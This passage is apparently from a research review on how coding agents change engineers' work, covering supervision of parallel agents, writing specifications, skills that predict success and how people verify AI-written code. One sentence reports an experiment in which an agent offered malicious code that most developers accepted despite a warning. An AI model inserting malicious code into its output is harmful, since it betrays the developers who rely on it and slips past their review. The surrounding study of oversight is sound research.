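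The study counts events on GitHub, although Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* presents these figures as changes in time. Uploading code counts as one coding event whether the code took ten minutes or two days to prepare. Reviewing another developer's pull request counts as project management, as do answering questions and organising bug reports. Reading a Copilot suggestion before accepting it leaves no public record. A developer who spent the afternoon checking AI-written code and then uploaded it would therefore appear to have been coding, while Vella and Blincoe would count much of that afternoon as supervision.

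Developers with access to Copilot also worked more independently. The number of people they collaborated with fell by 17 from a baseline of 22. They reviewed fewer pull requests from others and asked for less help. Copilot could have reduced their need for colleagues while also giving them more suggestions to evaluate, but these measures would capture only the first change.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain through Copilot use alone. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used the tool from about 10% to 16%. Even if all 16% had given up project management completely, and it had previously made up about 40% of their activity, the average for developers, the overall share would have fallen by only about 6 points. The measured fall is 10. Colleagues who gained access at the same time may have needed less help from everyone else, or the groups on either side of the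 cutoff may have differed in some way unrelated to Copilot. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size.

The type of tool explains only part of the disagreement. Completion tools leave a person writing the program, so they would plausibly lead to more coding than agents would. But *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) also examined GitHub Copilot in open-source projects and found that core contributors coded less and reviewed more. After Copilot arrived, each one could expect to review about 10 more pull requests a year, on top of an earlier average of 166. Vella and Blincoe summarise the change as 6.5% more code reviewed and a 19% drop in the core developers' own coding.

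The two Copilot results can both be true because using AI may save an engineer effort, while other people's use of it may create more work for that engineer. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the effect of a maintainer gaining access to Copilot. The later study covered projects after Copilot became available, when less experienced contributors could also produce more code that someone had to review.

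Agents can make this second effect much larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and each reviewer was reviewing roughly twice as many as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The doubling in reviews therefore does not mean that mental effort doubled. Some reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing to say, but others probably coped by giving each change less attention.

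### Supervising several agents

An agent can work for minutes or hours without its user, and many developers fill the wait by starting another. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at a Microsoft research organisation, half of them doctoral students on internships. The participants estimated that 45% of their coding involved several AI sessions at once, most often three. One recalled that programmers used to get a break while their code compiled. With five or six agents running, that participant was almost always answering questions or redirecting the work.

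All 14 interviewees reported that coordinating and monitoring their agent sessions took effort. Much of that effort went into switching between sessions. One developer concentrated on a second window and, on returning to the first, could not remember what that agent had been told to do. AI reduces the need to remember syntax, as Osborn argues, but a person running several agents has to remember what each one is doing, what it has tried and how its work affects the others. Half of the interviewees kept written logs to keep track of this. Dividing the work badly also wasted time. One interviewee found that reconciling two agents' changes to the same code took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

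Engineers cannot read code as fast as coding agents write it. Long and colleagues cite measurements of agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. An adult reads ordinary prose at about 5.3 tokens a second. A single agent running continuously therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and three agents write about 19 to 26 times as fast. Code usually takes even longer to read than prose, so supervisors have to skim, ask for summaries or inspect only the parts that seem risky.

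Engineers also have to decide when to step in. The interviewees watched for finished tasks, requests for clarification, errors and unexpected delays. They most often missed the requests and errors, so an agent might sit idle waiting for an answer to a question nobody had seen. Engineers may also see a warning and not act on it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code from an agent despite an explicit warning.

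To see whether a better display would help, Long and colleagues built a tool that planned the work, logged each session and flagged agents that needed attention. Sixteen developers at the company used the command-line or chat version of GitHub Copilot to work on two small applications, one with the new tool and one without. They had 20 minutes and six tasks for each. The tool raised the number of tasks completed per minute by 63% and the average peak number of agents running at once from 2.3 to 3.3. Participants reported switching less and putting less effort into tracking the agents.

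Participants did not, however, feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. A status display can show that an agent has stopped, but someone still has to look at the code to judge whether its approach makes sense. The experiment also excluded much of that work by design, since participants did not have to review or merge anything. In an ordinary job, someone would have had to review the additional tasks, so the gain would probably have been smaller.

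Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before generative AI. Lisanne Bainbridge described a job reduced to monitoring as "very boring but very responsible". Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that operators who relied on an automated decision aid were slower to take over when it failed, and that the aid did not reduce the workload they reported. Vella and Blincoe, who review this research, point out that engineers direct and correct AI throughout a task, which is more active than watching an industrial process. Engineers' work may become more like monitoring as agents work for longer between questions, because the engineer will have been less involved in the recent work when something fails.

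### Judging one's own understanding

Supervision also requires people to monitor their own thinking. Lev Tankelevitch and colleagues introduced this idea in their 2024 paper *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, which compares using generative AI to managing other people. Users have to know their own goals well enough to state them, judge whether they can evaluate the answer, and decide which tasks to delegate.

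A developer might ask an agent to add refunds to a shop's sales report and get back tidy code that passes its tests. Verification would establish whether the totals are right. Metacognition would prompt the developer to recognise, for instance, that they do not know how the shop records partial refunds and so cannot yet tell whether the tests cover them. A fluent answer can hide this gap because the developer never gets stuck while writing the code.

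Recent research has applied the idea mainly to students. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) argues that each exchange with an AI assistant calls for planning, monitoring and evaluation, but that students may skip these steps because a short prompt often produces a working solution. In *Plan More, Debug Less*, Phung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave 102 students in an introductory data science course a system that offered AI-written hints for planning, debugging or optimising a program. Students valued and used the planning hints most and rarely asked for help with optimisation. The study compared types of hint, so it does not show that AI had made the students' work more demanding.

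Research on coding agents has also taken up the idea. *MemoSync* (2026), which cites Tankelevitch and colleagues, is about metamemory, or knowledge of what one remembers, shared between a developer and an agent. The evidence on working engineers, though, is largely self-reported. Before the experiment by Long and colleagues, 15 of the 16 participants said they had difficulty reconstructing agents' decisions, and 10 were unsure when to intervene. In the survey by Vella and Blincoe, one engineer reported checking facts less than they had six months earlier, while another was spending more time asking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable. Either approach could have been right, depending on the code. Finding out would require comparing engineers' confidence in AI-written code with whether the code was correct, which neither study did.

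## Specifying what to build, and which abilities predict success

Before an agent can write a program, someone has to specify it, which means deciding and stating what it should do. *Rethinking Programming Skills in the Age of Generative AI* (Bolici, Crowston and colleagues) separates two skills that people often confuse. Framing means working out the problem, its parts and its limits, and prompting means putting the result into words that an AI model can act on. The paper draws on earlier research and includes no experiment of its own, but the distinction is useful because a person can write a clear prompt for the wrong program.

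### From a vague request to a precise one

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks for this:

> Email customers who leave things in their basket.

An agent would build something from that sentence, but someone has to find the real problem before deciding what it should build. The manager presumably wants to recover lost sales. If most customers leave when they see the delivery charge, a reminder will do little, and the shop would do better to show the charge earlier. But if the sales records show that many customers come back a day or two later, a reminder may be worth trying.

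The next job is to break the problem down. The program has to detect an abandoned basket, decide whether to write to its owner, compose the message and record that it went out. Then come the constraints, which any solution must respect, such as writing only to people who agreed to receive marketing. The hardest part is often foreseeing edge cases, the unusual situations in which an obvious solution goes wrong. A customer might place the order while the reminder is waiting to go out, or the item might sell out. A more precise request could read:

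> This feature aims to win back customers who were interrupted before paying. When a signed-in customer has left items in the basket for 24 hours without changing it or placing an order, the system sends one email listing the items at current prices. It emails only customers who agreed to marketing emails, and at most once in seven days. Just before sending, it checks the basket again and sends nothing if the customer has since placed an order or emptied it. It leaves out items that have sold out, and sends nothing if none remain. For example, if a customer adds a kettle at 15:00 on Monday and does nothing more, the email goes out at 15:00 on Tuesday. If the customer orders the kettle at 14:55 on Tuesday, no email goes out.

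Writing this doesn't require Python, but it draws on several kinds of knowledge. The rule about consent comes from knowing the business and the law. The instruction to check again comes more naturally to someone who has built software and knows that data can change after a program reads it but before it acts. The 24 hours and the seven days are judgements, and another shop could reasonably choose differently.

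Few people write a full specification in one go. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. Some corrections fixed the agent's mistakes, but others must have supplied information missing from the first request.

### How much a better request helps

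*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing requirements lower coding agents' success rates. It turned 100 freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000, into test tasks. An agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client, and then had to build the software without further help. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 6% of the tasks with no client contact, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. A second model, GLM-5.3 Flash, passed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same three conditions. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions.

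The 6% probably makes vague requests look worse than they are. To pass, a program had to start in a particular way and produce output in a particular form. An agent with no client to ask may have had no way of knowing these requirements. The simulated client, however, made clarification unrealistically easy, because it held the complete requirements and could answer any question about them. Real clients often know less, as Brooks argued. In the conversations behind the tasks, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation.

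Agents could take over some of this work by asking good questions, but they seldom ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents deliberately incomplete tasks, and most setups asked for clarification in about 9–11% of cases. The benchmark estimates that clarifying an incomplete goal would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points. So for now, the person making the request usually has to notice what is missing.

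Coding agents' success depends more on some details of a request than on others. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer described only the problem, sometimes adding a detail such as a link or a date. Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the same sparse, casual way, and seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer of them on average. Adding a description of the correct behavior raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and explaining why someone wanted a new feature raised success by up to 7. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference, and writing style made little. The seven models did not include the strongest ones from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which may be better at inferring what a user left out.

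*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found a larger drop in success and a different order of importance among the missing details. Removing information from bug reports reduced an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error had the strongest association with success, and the expected behaviour mattered less, though the estimates were too uncertain to settle the ranking. The two results are more compatible than they first appear, because the sparse requests that Kim and colleagues tested still described what had gone wrong, whereas Vijayvargiya and colleagues could remove the error itself. An agent fixing a bug probably needs to know what failed before it can make much use of the expected behaviour.

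Teaching people to specify what they want seems possible but slow. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) randomly assigned sessions of first-year engineering students to a 45-minute lesson in either prompting or reading code. The prompting lesson included a template that asked for the input, the output, the steps from one to the other and an example. In the tests before and after, students saw only pairs of inputs and outputs, worked out the rule and described it to a language model. Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 after the code-reading lesson. With 55 students in the analysis, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and some of it may have come from practising on the same kind of problem. Each standard deviation of extra programming experience was associated with 0.56 more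 problems solved out of eight, even though nobody had to write code.

### The Zürich experiment

Thorgeirsson and colleagues ran a vibe-coding experiment at ETH Zürich to test which abilities explain differences like these. All 100 students had taken an introductory computer science course, had already used language models for programming and spoke good English. The tool used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, to generate complete applications from chat messages, and it hid the code throughout.

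Each student had three tasks. In two, drawn from proposals by a panel of eight experts, students copied or extended realistic applications for planning meals and for scheduling courses and exams. The third used a toy application with meaningless labels, so that the model could not infer the requirements from a familiar name such as "meal planner". For every task, students explored a working sample and then described what they wanted in their own words, with no written description to paste into the chat. A grader who did not know the students' test scores rated each feature of the results.

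The students also took three tests. One had 12 computer science questions in pseudocode, a notation that belongs to no particular programming language. Another had 16 reasoning puzzles, and the third asked for an essay explaining a technical concept to an educated non-expert. All three scores correlated with the quality of the applications:

| Test | Correlation with quality | After controlling for reasoning |
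|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 (p = 0.005) |
| Reasoning | 0.35 | – |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 (p = 0.066) |

The last column deals with an obvious objection. Students who scored well in computer science also tended to reason well (r = 0.42), so the first correlation might only show that clever students do better. A partial correlation removes what a third variable, z, can account for in the relationship between x and y:

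r(xy, without z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

For computer science, the partial correlation is (0.386 − 0.417 × 0.352) / √((1 − 0.417²)(1 − 0.352²)), or 0.28, so computer science still predicted success among students with similar reasoning scores. The result for writing fell just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

Writing may still matter once reasoning is taken into account. The 95% confidence interval for its partial correlation runs from −0.01 to 0.39, which includes both no relationship and one stronger than the estimate for computer science. The reasoning test was also rather unreliable, with an internal consistency of 0.63, below the common minimum of 0.7. Controlling for an unreliable test removes only part of the influence of reasoning, so some of the 0.28 correlation for computer science may still reflect general ability.

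In a second calculation, computer science and writing skills together account for 20.8% of the variation in quality, compared with 15.0% for computer science alone and 8.3% for writing alone. Adding computer science to writing therefore explains another 12.5 percentage points, about twice the 5.9 that writing adds to computer science. This comparison does not control for reasoning, and it leaves almost four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

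The prompts offer some evidence of how writing skill helps. An expert rated them for coherence, clarity and suitable detail without seeing the applications or the test scores. Students who wrote better prompts also tended to write better essays (r = 0.35) and build better applications (r = 0.48). In a statistical model in which writing skill affects results partly through prompt quality, prompt quality accounted for about 52% of the link between writing skill and success. Students who used more varied vocabulary in their prompts also did better. But failing attempts could also have lowered the prompt ratings, because the expert graded each student's whole series of prompts for a task, and a series full of complaints about things that still did not work would look worse.

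Writing correlated about as strongly with results on the application with meaningless labels (0.24) as with results on the task of adding a feature (0.25), and less strongly with results on the copying task (0.15). Thorgeirsson and colleagues had expected writing to matter most for the first of these, since the model could not fill gaps there from its knowledge of similar programs.

It is less clear why computer science should help people who cannot see any code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that students learn to break problems down or pick up the right technical vocabulary. They cite a 2025 study by Lucchetti and colleagues that favours the first explanation. It found that the information in novices' prompts predicted success better than their technical vocabulary did, and that rewording a prompt without adding information rarely helped.

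Students who used language models more often tended to do worse at vibe coding (r = −0.26) and at writing (r = −0.28). Frequency of use had no relationship with computer science scores. Frequent use may weaken people's writing, or weaker writers may use AI more often, and a single survey question about frequency is not enough to tell which. The analysis was exploratory, which makes a chance finding more likely. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that the computer science students succeeded because they had more practice with AI.

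All the tasks were small graphical applications with strict time limits, and several students ran out of time close to a working solution. In ordinary work, knowledge of computer science could also help people read and repair the code, so Thorgeirsson and colleagues regard their estimate of its role as a lower bound. That is plausible for the tool they tested, but a newer agent that supplies more of the missing detail could make this knowledge less important.

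### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

The Zürich students all built the same things, whereas Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines people who chose their own work. Published in June, it covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each session from its transcript. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read individual transcripts.

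The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered details such as which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. People therefore still do most of the specifying, but agents already make nearly a third of the planning decisions. These percentages weight every decision equally, so they do not show whether users made the important ones.

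The model also rated each user's expertise at the task in hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more than the reverse. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert at the task because they know exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce and catch the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

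A session counted as a success if the model judged from the transcript that the user had achieved their goal. "Verified success" also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. Trouble means evidence of failure along the way, such as an error or a frustrated user. The rates below compare sessions of the same kind, on the same subject, in the same month and with similar estimated value, and adjust for whether the user worked in software.

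| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the task seems to be enough for most of the benefit. Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice, but much of that gap comes from differences in the work and the people. After controlling for these, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output, which compounds over the four steps from novice to expert to about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output.

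The main weakness is that expertise and success are both measured from the same transcript. When a session goes well, the user has less reason to sound confused and the agent has less reason to correct them, so success can make a person look expert. Asking the agent to verify its work also raises a user's expertise rating and produces the passing tests that turn a success into a verified one. This overlap cannot explain the whole relationship, because the looser measure of success, which needs no hard evidence, rises with expertise too. But expertise probably contributes less than the doubling of verified success suggests.

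The classifications passed some checks. Automatic records showed changed code in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code. There is no such record for checking its judgements about expertise, and Anthropic acknowledges that long, complex sessions are hard even for people to label. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the software afterwards.

Occupation made much less difference than rated expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers scored slightly higher. Managers may be good at delegating, but they may also be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which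 counts as evidence of success. Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant to successful programming.

Anthropic gains if people outside software believe they can use its tool. Only Anthropic has access to these transcripts, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. But it published the text of its classifiers and several findings that weaken its case, including the caveat about managers.

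### Whether a coding background matters

Knowledge of computer science predicted success in Zürich even though the students never saw the code, yet accountants and lawyers using Claude Code did nearly as well as software engineers. The two findings are reported in different units, but that doesn't explain the gap between them. If the two occupational groups were equal in size, success rates of 34% and 29% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.05 between working in software and succeeding, compared with 0.39 between knowledge and success in Zürich. A yes-or-no measure of success is cruder than a graded one, but splitting the Zürich students into high and low halves on both knowledge and success would still leave a correlation of roughly 0.26, about five times as large as the one for occupation.

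The studies measured different things, which explains much of the difference in their results. Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested people's knowledge of computer science. Anthropic inferred people's occupations, and it told its model not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job. A physicist who has written simulations for 20 years therefore counts as a non-software worker, as does an analyst with a computer science degree. Scientists and people in business and finance are among the largest groups outside software, and many of them may program. Anthropic's finding that people without software jobs do well therefore doesn't establish that people without coding knowledge do.

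The expertise rating has the opposite problem. It measures command of the task, and most of the tasks involved software, although Anthropic describes it as domain expertise and contrasts it with coding proficiency. The engineer new to a programming language gets a low rating for lacking technical knowledge. Anthropic's example of an expert is a user who shows deep knowledge of the codebase and its technical environment. Some of the benefit credited to domain expertise must therefore come from knowing about software, which brings the result closer to the one from Zürich.

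The tasks differed as well. The Zürich panel chose applications that any student could understand, so knowing the subject gave little advantage and general skills such as breaking down a problem could matter more. Claude Code users chose their own tasks, and many presumably worked on problems they knew well. A lawyer who wants to find contracts with a missing clause already knows what the clause looks like, where it should appear and which exceptions are acceptable. That knowledge can make up for a weaker grasp of programming, at least in a small tool. Anthropic compared sessions of similar estimated value when it measured expertise, but an engineer's change to a large existing system may still be much harder than a lawyer's new script with the same estimated value.

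An experiment that gave students the specification supports the same conclusion. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe from a written list of requirements. Some used an agent based on the older model GPT-4.1, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code. Knowledge of web programming predicted the accuracy of the first version among chatbot users but not among agent users, and about 79% of the prompts to the agent copied the requirements. When someone else has written the specification, programming knowledge may add little to a first version built with an agent. However, only about 27 students used the agent and nearly all of them scored highly, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Knowledge still predicted how well the students understood their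 final code.

The Zürich study and the prompting lesson that Tran and colleagues tested suggest that programming knowledge predicts success when people have to work out an unfamiliar program's behaviour for themselves, but not when they can copy a finished specification. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) adds some support. It surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers who vibe code. The professionals reported giving the AI richer context, while the non-developers more often left all the code generation to it. These are self-reports, and richer context does not guarantee a better result.

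The way each study measured success may also hide some of the value of a coding background. In Zürich, an outsider checked every feature. In the Claude Code data, a user's confirmation can count as hard evidence, and a user who cannot see a fault will confirm that faulty software works. Even among 33 computing students surveyed in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), only 36% believed they could assess whether an agent's code was correct, while 61% believed they could instruct the agent to get the result they wanted. If people outside software overlook more faults than engineers do, the true gap between them is wider than five points.

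Differences between the samples explain the Zürich result less well. Everyone there had taken a computer science course, and excluding complete beginners would normally weaken a correlation. Selection matters more in the Claude Code data, because people outside software who choose a coding agent and keep using it are probably more technically able than their colleagues. The newer models behind Claude Code may also have needed less guidance than Claude Sonnet 4 did. But the gap between occupations stayed at about five points for seven months, and it should have narrowed if improving models were quickly making a software background unnecessary.

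Differences in the measures and tasks can therefore account for most of the disagreement, so both findings can hold. Knowing the problem lets a person say what the software must do, and knowing computer science helps them break the problem down and foresee where the software will go wrong. The occupational comparison did not test whether programmers still need to know computer science, though an employer who read only that comparison might conclude that they don't.

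A direct test would give the same problem to people whose knowledge of the business and knowledge of computing vary independently, and have outsiders grade the software. None of these studies did this, and the wider literature offers little help. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) reviews 144 sources to examine how vibe coding differs by audience and task. It reports no finding on how novices and experts differ, because it recorded which audience each source addressed but not whether the source compared the two.

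## Checking and understanding code that AI wrote

Someone who has a coding agent write a program still has to find out whether it works. Verification depends partly on tools and partly on skill, and some people are much better at it than others. Engineers who write their own code do much of this checking as they go, because choosing each line makes them think about what it will do. By the end, they have a mental model of the program. Someone who gets finished code from an agent has to build that model afterwards by studying the code.

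### Five steps in checking a change

Suppose the online shop gives an agent the specification for its reminder emails, and the agent writes this function to decide who gets one:

```python
def should_email(customer, basket, now):
    return (
        customer.accepts_marketing
        and len(basket.items) > 0
        and now - basket.last_changed >= timedelta(hours=24)
        and now - customer.last_reminder >= timedelta(days=7)
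    )
```

Checking a code change properly takes at least five steps, and people move back and forth between them. Much research has described code review as reading from top to bottom, but *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) points out that this does not explain how reviewers handle large changes.

The reviewer first reads the code and works out that the function has four conditions, all of which must hold. This takes working memory and the ability to recognise familiar patterns. Reading fails when there is too much to keep in mind, or when the code looks so familiar that the reader stops examining it. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. They accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as written by AI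 or by a person had no statistically supported effect.

The reviewer also has to form an expectation of what the code should do in a particular case, without relying on the code for the answer. For example, a customer who has never had a reminder should be able to get one. Forming this expectation takes domain expertise, and also the metacognition to notice when that expertise is missing. Reviewers fail at this step when they read a plausible answer first and adopt it as the standard. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments with AI decision aids in which people accepted fewer wrong answers if they had to work on the problem before seeing the AI's answer, though this took more effort.

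Testing compares the expected result with the actual one. It takes critical thinking because a useful test must be able to prove the code wrong. If a customer has never had a reminder, `last_reminder` is empty, and the program crashes when it subtracts that value from a date. But Python stops checking conditions at the first false one, so the crash occurs only if the basket is at least 24 hours old, and a hurried test with a fresh basket would pass. Tests also miss a fault when they are based on the same assumptions as the code. An agent that wrote a function without handling new customers may also leave them out of its tests.

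Next, the reviewer checks how the change affects the rest of the system. Suppose the agent fixes the crash, but another program refreshes the prices in every basket once an hour and updates `last_changed` each time. No basket ever appears to be 24 hours old, so the shop never sends a reminder. The function can pass all its own tests, and nothing reports an error. To find the cause, the reviewer needs a mental model of the wider system or the patience to search it.

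Finally, the reviewer accepts the change, rejects it or asks for more evidence. This takes judgement, because no amount of checking removes all doubt and the right amount depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Failing to send a reminder loses a sale, but emailing someone who refused marketing may break the law. Reviewers make bad decisions when they are short of time or when nobody is clearly responsible for the code.

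Reviewers say they apply a stricter standard to code written by AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about changes written by people and by AI. For an AI-written change, 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve it, compared with 29% for a human-written one. They also gave test coverage less weight when the change was written by AI. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. Unclear ownership would lead 29% to pause their review of an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one.

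### When delegating pays

A simple model shows how much depends on the reviewer's ability to find defects. Delegating a task saves time if

G + V + p·d·R + p(1−d)·L < W

Here G is the time spent generating the code, V is the time spent checking it, and W is the time it would take to write the code oneself. The code has a defect with probability p, and the reviewer detects it with probability d. Repairing a detected defect takes time R, while a missed defect causes a loss L, measured in the same units.

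Take some invented values in minutes: W = 120, G = 5, V = 25, R = 30 and L = 400, with a 30% chance of a defect. The expected cost then depends on d:

| Detection rate | Generating and checking | Repairs | Missed defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 8 | 12 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 4 | 72 | 106 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 2 | 96 | 128 |

All three reviewers use the same agent and spend 25 minutes checking its code. The first saves more than an hour by delegating, while the third would be faster writing the code themselves. Delegating saves time once a reviewer's detection rate exceeds 27%, and each additional ten percentage points saves another 11 minutes. An engineer who delegates ten tasks a day relies on detecting errors ten times a day, although the skill was also useful before AI.

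Checking saves an expected p·d·(L − R) minutes. At a detection rate of 0.2, that is 22 minutes, but checking takes 25, so a reviewer this poor loses time by doing it. Checking also saves less time as AI improves. For a reviewer who finds 90% of defects, it saves time overall only if the chance of a defect is above 7.5%. That threshold falls to 0.7% if a missed defect takes up 4,000 minutes. As models make fewer mistakes, skill at detection should therefore lose value on small internal tools long before it does on payment systems.

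The model treats code that people write themselves as free of defects, which makes W look better than it should. It also treats V and d as separate, though a reviewer can usually find more defects by spending longer. Finally, it counts every minute of checking equally, though reviewers tire. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the developer Simon Willison, who reports being mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from supervising agents.

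### How carefully people check

People can rely too much on AI by accepting wrong output, or too little by rejecting or laboriously rechecking correct output. Researchers who study automation therefore want calibrated trust, in which people rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, is the best-known survey on the subject. It covered 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all using ChatGPT. Only 59 had computing or mathematical jobs. The participants described 936 real tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them, which could mean setting a clear goal, refining a prompt or checking the answer.

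Participants were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. Each additional point on a five-point confidence scale roughly halved the odds, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Participants who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the output, were more likely to report critical thinking.

Lee and colleagues also measured each person's general trust in AI, which had no clear relationship with whether people thought critically once the analysis included their confidence in the AI for the particular task. But people with more trust reported that AI saved them more effort in four of six mental activities: recalling information, applying it, analysing a problem and evaluating the result. The link was strongest for evaluation, where people whose trust was one standard deviation higher reported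 about a quarter of a point less effort on a five-point scale. People said evaluation took less effort with AI in 55% of the tasks for which they rated it, the lowest share of the six activities, and more effort in 16%.

These results fit the idea that trust makes people careless, but they don't establish it. People may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. Lower effort could also mean that AI helped them think, or that they confused critical thinking with work in general. Above all, Lee and colleagues did not check whether the AI's answers were right, so they could not separate over-reliance from well-placed trust. The participants' explanations are more informative. Of the 319 participants, 83 gave trust in AI or reliance on it as a reason not to think critically, 58 described difficulty inspecting the answers, and 44 said they lacked time.

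Trust in AI coding tools can grow quickly with use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students as they used GitHub Copilot for ten days, and their trust rose on average. Students gave good reasons, such as having seen the tool produce correct code, but a run of correct answers also gives people less reason to check the next one closely.

Engineers who use coding agents can stop paying attention for much of the work. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a software company in the Philippines use Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that found and copied data between spreadsheets. All four paid close attention at the start, and three read the agent's plan carefully. While the agent wrote and ran the code, two looked around the room. The most experienced engineer refused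 to read the output, which gave the paper its title. At the end, the engineers mostly checked the spreadsheet, not the code.

Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script had. Two understood what the first function did, and two could analyse the code adequately and felt confident that it would handle unusual cases. Four people are too few to estimate how common this is, and the study did not compare them with engineers who had written the script by hand. Their behaviour was not clearly wrong, since inspecting the spreadsheet was a sensible check for a script that might run once, and the number of functions hardly matters. The same habits would be more worrying with code that has to run every night on new files.

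Larger studies suggest that partial reading is normal. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a November survey of 116 people, 25% said they read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. All but one of those who answered had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though most engineers could probably say the same about code from colleagues. People who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more subtle bugs (ρ = 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings). Those with more experience read more carefully, but this relationship was weaker (ρ = 0.27). The results are all self-reported, and someone who uses AI all day has more chances both to skim and to run into a bug.

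Reviewers in experiments take longer over code they believe came from AI. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 engineers from 20 organisations as they reviewed short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of an AI tool. Participants looked at complex passages for up to 60% longer when those passages had the label. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped between points, which indicates how finely someone is reading. The researchers had planted faults in the files but chose not to measure who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

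At work, the amount of code can make it harder for engineers to check it as carefully as they intend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so a few very active contributors must account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines.

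The practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey may sincerely hold AI to a higher standard but apply that standard to only some of what they receive. At one company, He and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

### How many defects get through

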